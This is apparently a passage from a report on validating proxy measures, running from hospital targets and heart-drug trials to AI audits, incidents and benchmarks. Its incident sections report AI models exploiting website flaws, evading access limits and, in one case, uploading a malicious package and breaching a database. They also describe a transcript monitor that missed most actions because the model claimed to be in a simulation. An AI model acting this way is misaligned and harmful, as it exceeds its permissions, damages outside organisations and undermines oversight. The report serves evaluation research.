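In *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Carol Propper and colleagues compared how waits for planned treatment changed in England and Scotland. Scotland had a similar tax-funded health service but did not adopt England's system of publicity and sanctions. They found that the policy reduced the share of English patients who waited more than six months by roughly six to nine percentage points. A follow-up paper in 2010 found no sign that hospitals had achieved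 this by neglecting less closely monitored work or by sending patients home in worse health.

False records could account for some of the difference, but the known cases are too few to explain it. About a million people were on England's waiting list at the time, so 6,000 altered records would be around 0.6 percent of it. Auditors may have missed others, but they would have had to miss most of them for false records to explain the difference.

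Both findings can be true. A national average wouldn't reveal that 25 patients went blind, and waits could still have fallen for other patients. Unlike a higher reading score or refusal rate, a shorter wait is something patients want for its own sake, so a real reduction is already part of the goal. Rewarding a measure is safer when what it counts is valuable in itself and someone independent checks for harm elsewhere.

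### Who pays for the check

An outside checker may also want to please someone. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which some factories kept this arrangement and others were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of these auditors' measurements.

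Auditors chosen by the plants tended to report emissions just under the legal limit, even when true emissions were higher. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. This meets the test for both safeguards, since the researchers knew the true emissions and the plants changed their behavior. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Measuring emissions is also much easier than measuring whether an AI model would misbehave.

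For AI companies, payment is only part of the problem, because an evaluator also needs access to models and records.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own safety team | The company | The company | What the company chooses |
| METR's 2026 pilot | Mainly METR's donors | The company | METR's report, with company redactions |
| UK AISI | British taxpayers | Mostly the company, by agreement | What the institute publishes |
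| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | The company | The company, under a legal duty | A redacted report |

METR loses no fee when it criticizes a company, as it did when it judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but it could lose access to the company's next model. A government institute faces a similar risk where testing is voluntary. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back can soften its criticism without any threat or request from the company.

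### The Illinois audits

Illinois has dealt with access by making the check compulsory. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires annual independent audits, which California's and New York's laws don't, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying on developers' own reports to having someone verify them.

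The audits begin in 2028 and apply to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the developer hires and pays the auditor, but the auditor may have no other financial interest in the company, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also be competent. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

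The rule about fees prevents the crudest kind of pressure, but a company can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. Auditors therefore still have an incentive to be lenient, which the Gujarat experiment removed. Illinois could copy that experiment by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, though very few firms may be qualified to do the work.

The audit also checks compliance, which is narrower than safety. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes what a developer's safety framework has to address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models. The company still writes the framework, so if it promises to run a weak test and does so every time, an auditor could truthfully report that it complied.

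Even a compliance audit could catch a good deal. An auditor doesn't have to repeat every test to find a pattern of bad records. If 5 percent of a company's test records are wrong, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 60 is about

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

The auditor would have to recognize errors when they saw them, and the sample would have to come from all the records, not just those the company selected. Even then, the sample would not include tests that nobody ran.

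### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to explain what the documents leave out. This became a public dispute on 1 October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) says the report concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) added the next day that an internal investigation had found they mishandled sensitive material.

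The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

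OpenAI responded on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and committed a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't say publicly what the researchers had shared or which rule they had broken.

Both accounts could be at least partly true. Talking to METR could have been part of Korbak's job, and he could still have told it something OpenAI's rules didn't allow. A company has legitimate secrets, including security details that could help an attacker, and it can't let each employee decide alone what to disclose. But without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for helping its evaluator.

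The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who was right. The three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, METR may get shorter answers on its next visit and may not be able to tell what it has missed. The Illinois law protects employees who raise safety concerns and requires confidential channels for doing so, but these protections may not cover an ordinary conversation with a private evaluator. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its rules for what staff may tell outside evaluators and letting the evaluators report when someone wasn't allowed to answer.

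## Testing measures against outcomes, and replacing them

An independent auditor can honestly report a number that has little to do with the goal. To find out whether a number matters, someone has to compare it with an outcome, something people care about for its own sake, such as whether a patient lives. Researchers validate a proxy by showing that changing it changes the outcome. This is stronger evidence than a correlation. In the earlier example of three military units, the correlation stayed perfect while the goal fell by half.

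### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, causing extra beats in which a lower chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors feared these beats could turn into ventricular fibrillation, a quivering that stops the heart from pumping. Patients with frequent extra beats were also more likely to die, so it seemed obvious that suppressing the beats with drugs would save lives.

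Starting in 1987, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* names the three drugs as encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

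According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients got encainide or flecainide and 743 got a placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs early, after an average of ten months. Patients taking them were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and 3.6 times as likely to die of an arrhythmia. The full 1991 report listed 63 deaths with the drugs and 26 with placebo. A follow-on trial of moricizine also ended early because more of the treated patients died.

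The correlation was real but came largely from a common cause. A badly damaged heart produces more extra beats and is more likely to fail. The drugs removed the extra beats without repairing the damage, and they interfered with the electrical signals that keep the heart in rhythm. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about equally common in both groups but killed more of the treated patients.

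*Outcome based subgroup analysis* gives the results of a smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, in which the proxy looked good while patients were dying.

| | Lorcainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Died within six weeks | 9 of 48 | 1 of 47 |
| Severe arrhythmias in week six, among patients still available | 2 of 24 | 13 of 34 |

Patients who died before week six could not be counted as having an arrhythmia then, so the drug may have looked effective partly because the sickest patients taking it had died. Cowley and colleagues, who ran the trial, called lorcainide "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent" and said they had not designed the study to measure survival. They finished the trial in 1980 but did not publish it until 1993, too late to warn anyone planning CAST.

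Doctors later made the opposite mistake by applying CAST's results too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against giving flecainide to heart attack survivors with weak hearts, but objects that doctors extended the warning to other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. A trial that discredits a proxy in one group of patients doesn't show whether the proxy works in another.

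### When medicine accepts a surrogate

Medical researchers call a proxy that replaces an outcome in a trial a surrogate endpoint. One way to judge a surrogate is to look across many trials. For each trial i, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, Sᵢ, and on the outcome, Oᵢ, and fit a line:

Oᵢ = a + b × Sᵢ

If a is near zero and the trials lie close to the line, a new drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on patients fairly well. CAST would appear on such a graph as a large improvement in the surrogate and a large reduction in survival.

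The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts some surrogates for ordinary approval. Blood pressure is one, because trials of several kinds of drug have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. Since 1992 the FDA has also granted accelerated approval on less certain surrogates if they are "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

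Critics say confirmation often comes too late. In 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumor growth. Later trials did not show that patients lived longer, and the FDA withdrew its approval for that use in 2011. Since 2022 the agency has been able to require that the confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Defenders say survival data can take years to collect, and waiting for it would have been disastrous for AIDS patients in the early 1990s.

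AI safety could borrow the idea of provisional acceptance. A company could use an unvalidated benchmark to make a decision now, but commit to having someone compare the benchmark's results with the model's behavior in use by a set date.

### Incidents as outcomes

The most direct outcomes available for testing AI safety measures are harmful things that models have done. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. California's definition mostly covers incidents that injure or kill someone, along with models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk. It would miss many of the less serious failures, which are much more common and so more useful for checking a test.

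Companies have disclosed some of these voluntarily. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, the company described four kinds of behavior on real websites:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
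- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. In one case, reported in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, but left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House on the government cases and notified each agency involved.

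Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a sensible precaution, but Anthropic will also learn less from future evaluations about how the model treats real websites.

A list of incidents doesn't give a rate, because nobody can tell from it how many opportunities the model had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports the number of runs: Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI hacking exercise, or 21 percent. This rate applies only to a hacking task with the model's cyber safeguards turned off, but another model could attempt the same task in a sealed network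 for comparison.

The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. In August, it found a fourth among transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, chosen more widely, and found nothing else as severe. If regulators or customers punished companies for high incident counts, the easiest way for a company to lower its count would be to search less.

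### What the incidents revealed about the tests

In the worst of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and that could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets.

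Before the incident, Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. In light of the incident, the company now considers removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

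This was arguably more a failure of measurement than of displacement, because the contrary evidence was weak at the time. But the tests were too imprecise to base the decision on. A difference "within the noise" can mean either that two versions are equally safe or that the test couldn't detect a difference.

Anthropic also used the incident to test one of its monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. It classified the others as permitted because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Because Anthropic knew what had really happened, it could find a weakness that a high score on invented cases might have hidden.

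### Comparing predictions with real use

Companies can test their measures without waiting for a serious incident by predicting how often a model will do something minor but undesirable, then releasing it and counting how often it does. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI did this by replaying old conversations with a new model. OpenAI did something similar with coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra.

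The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the research covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see data from real use, so they couldn't adjust the method to fit the results. When the rate of a type of misbehavior changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time.

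That is a good result, though it rests on few cases. In one comparison, the simulation's estimates were more accurate for eight of the 11 categories with large changes than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask once a model can do something new. But OpenAI made a prediction that could have turned out wrong, and refusal scores usually lack that kind of evidence.

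Outsiders don't have access to the private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ask whether public chat datasets could be used instead. If so, a university could check a company's prediction without needing the company's permission.

Even a very large replay can't rule out rare harms. If a company replays n conversations and finds no case of some harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For 1.3 million conversations, that is about 2.3 per million. At that rate, a model would cause the harm about 2,300 times in a billion conversations.

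### Near misses

Anthropic called the incidents "valuable warning shots". Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters and show which protections failed. In the September cases, someone had misconfigured the network, the model then behaved recklessly, and at least one monitor would not have detected this.

However, a count of near misses is also a proxy. Extra heartbeats looked like near misses, and the drugs that suppressed them killed people. A company that trains its models to avoid every kind of incident it has seen will probably record fewer incidents. The models may have become more careful in general, or they may have learned to avoid only the behavior that monitors catch. Testing them on kinds of failure left out of training would help show which.

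No one can validate a measure against a catastrophe that has never happened. The equation for surrogates would have no values of Oᵢ from which to estimate b. Researchers can validate measures of some steps toward a catastrophe, for example by checking whether a hacking test predicts success against real software, but they have to rely on argument for the other steps. That argument is weakest where a future model might behave differently from all its predecessors.

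### Withdrawing a benchmark

Useful measures can also become worse. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem from open-source software and runs tests on its solution. It measures coding skill rather than safety, but OpenAI tracks such skills under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems and keep 500.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 percent of the problems had serious flaws. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the problem description, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

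This comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If a model could not fairly solve any of them, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. Most of the remaining improvement would have to come from guessing or remembering the answers. OpenAI also found signs of memorization, as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks.

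OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. By that estimate, sound tasks can account for at most about 70 percentage points, so the best model must have passed some broken ones, perhaps because their tests were too lenient or because it had seen the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit, found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

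A company has an interest in which benchmarks survive, and could look for flaws only in those where a rival is ahead. OpenAI reduced this concern by publishing examples that anyone could check. But its first audit covered only problems that were difficult for its own model, and did not check the other 362 for flaws.

### Hidden questions, dated versions and expiry

OpenAI now recommends tests that experts write privately. Hidden questions are harder to train on, but outsiders can't inspect them for the flaws that ruined SWE-bench Verified. Testing a commercial model also usually requires sending the questions to its developer's computers. A reasonable compromise is to let independent reviewers see the questions and to publish them once they are no longer in use.

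Another option is to replace the questions on a schedule and date each version. One of the developers interviewed by Li and colleagues assumes that models will learn any question he publishes, so he estimates an "expiration date" for each dataset. Another had planned to maintain a benchmark but lost the incentive after hearing nothing about whether anyone used it. Li and colleagues suggest shared rules for when to update or retire a benchmark, for example when models saturate it or its questions no longer resemble what people ask. Agreeing on the rules in advance would make it harder to drop a test just because its results had become embarrassing.

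Replacing a measure breaks the trend because new scores aren't comparable with old ones, as happened when the United States revised its ratings of Vietnamese hamlets in 1969. With AI tests, running old models on the new test can preserve much of the trend.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 70 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 55 |
| C (newest) | not run | 65 |

On the new test, the step from B to C is twice as large as the step from A to B. Without A's score on that test, a reader might think both steps were ten points. A can be scored on the new test only if it is still available, so companies should keep old models for at least as long as people need the trend.

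### Ten proposals for safety benchmarks

Yu and colleagues made ten recommendations in January 2026, and their review of 210 safety benchmarks shows how far existing practice already followed them.

| Recommendation | What the review found | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State what the benchmark leaves out | 34% do this | Minority practice |
| Search for unexpected failures | 33 look for new forms of known risks, and 2 for unforeseen risks | Rare |
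| Include known machine-learning failures, such as unfamiliar data | 5 do this | Rare |
| Weight failures by how often people make such requests | The paper works through an example | Demonstrated |
| Justify severity scales | 14 do this | Rare |
| Quantify uncertainty and add a safety margin | 94% mention uncertainty, mostly in disclaimers | Margins remain advice |
| Define the harm and whose values count | 38% use an established framework or standard | Minority practice |
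| Record exact versions and settings | No overall count | Unclear |
| Base tests on real use | 68% use isolated single exchanges | Partly tried |
| Keep revising with the people affected | A few benchmarks update regularly | Mostly advice |

A later version of the paper tries several of these together in a benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. It multiplies each model's shortcomings by their severity and by the estimated number of teenagers affected. For suicide attempts that cause injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had about 14 times the estimated burden of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, because OpenAI has many more users. Both models gave inadequate answers 12.5 percent of the time, and the paper's figures imply a lower burden per conversation for Sol (0.34 compared with 0.52). The total burden is useful to a health department deciding which company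 to call first, but misleading to a parent choosing a chatbot.

Adding more factors also creates more chances for error. The paper's formula for weighting failures gives Claude 3 Haiku an exposure on violence and extremism of (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0015, but the paper prints 0.0115. For sexual content, the formula gives (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0090, but the paper prints 0.0012. The printed figures reverse the order of the two categories, so a company relying on them would work on the wrong problem first.

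The teenage benchmark has not been validated either. An AI model graded the answers and agreed exactly with an expert on 77 percent of a sample of 30, but Yu and colleagues stress that their estimates are not observed harm. For common problems like these, a company could run a trial more like CAST, randomly giving consenting users one of two acceptable versions of a model and having independent researchers ask later how they were doing. If the version with the better score did not leave people better off, the company would know not to rely on that score.
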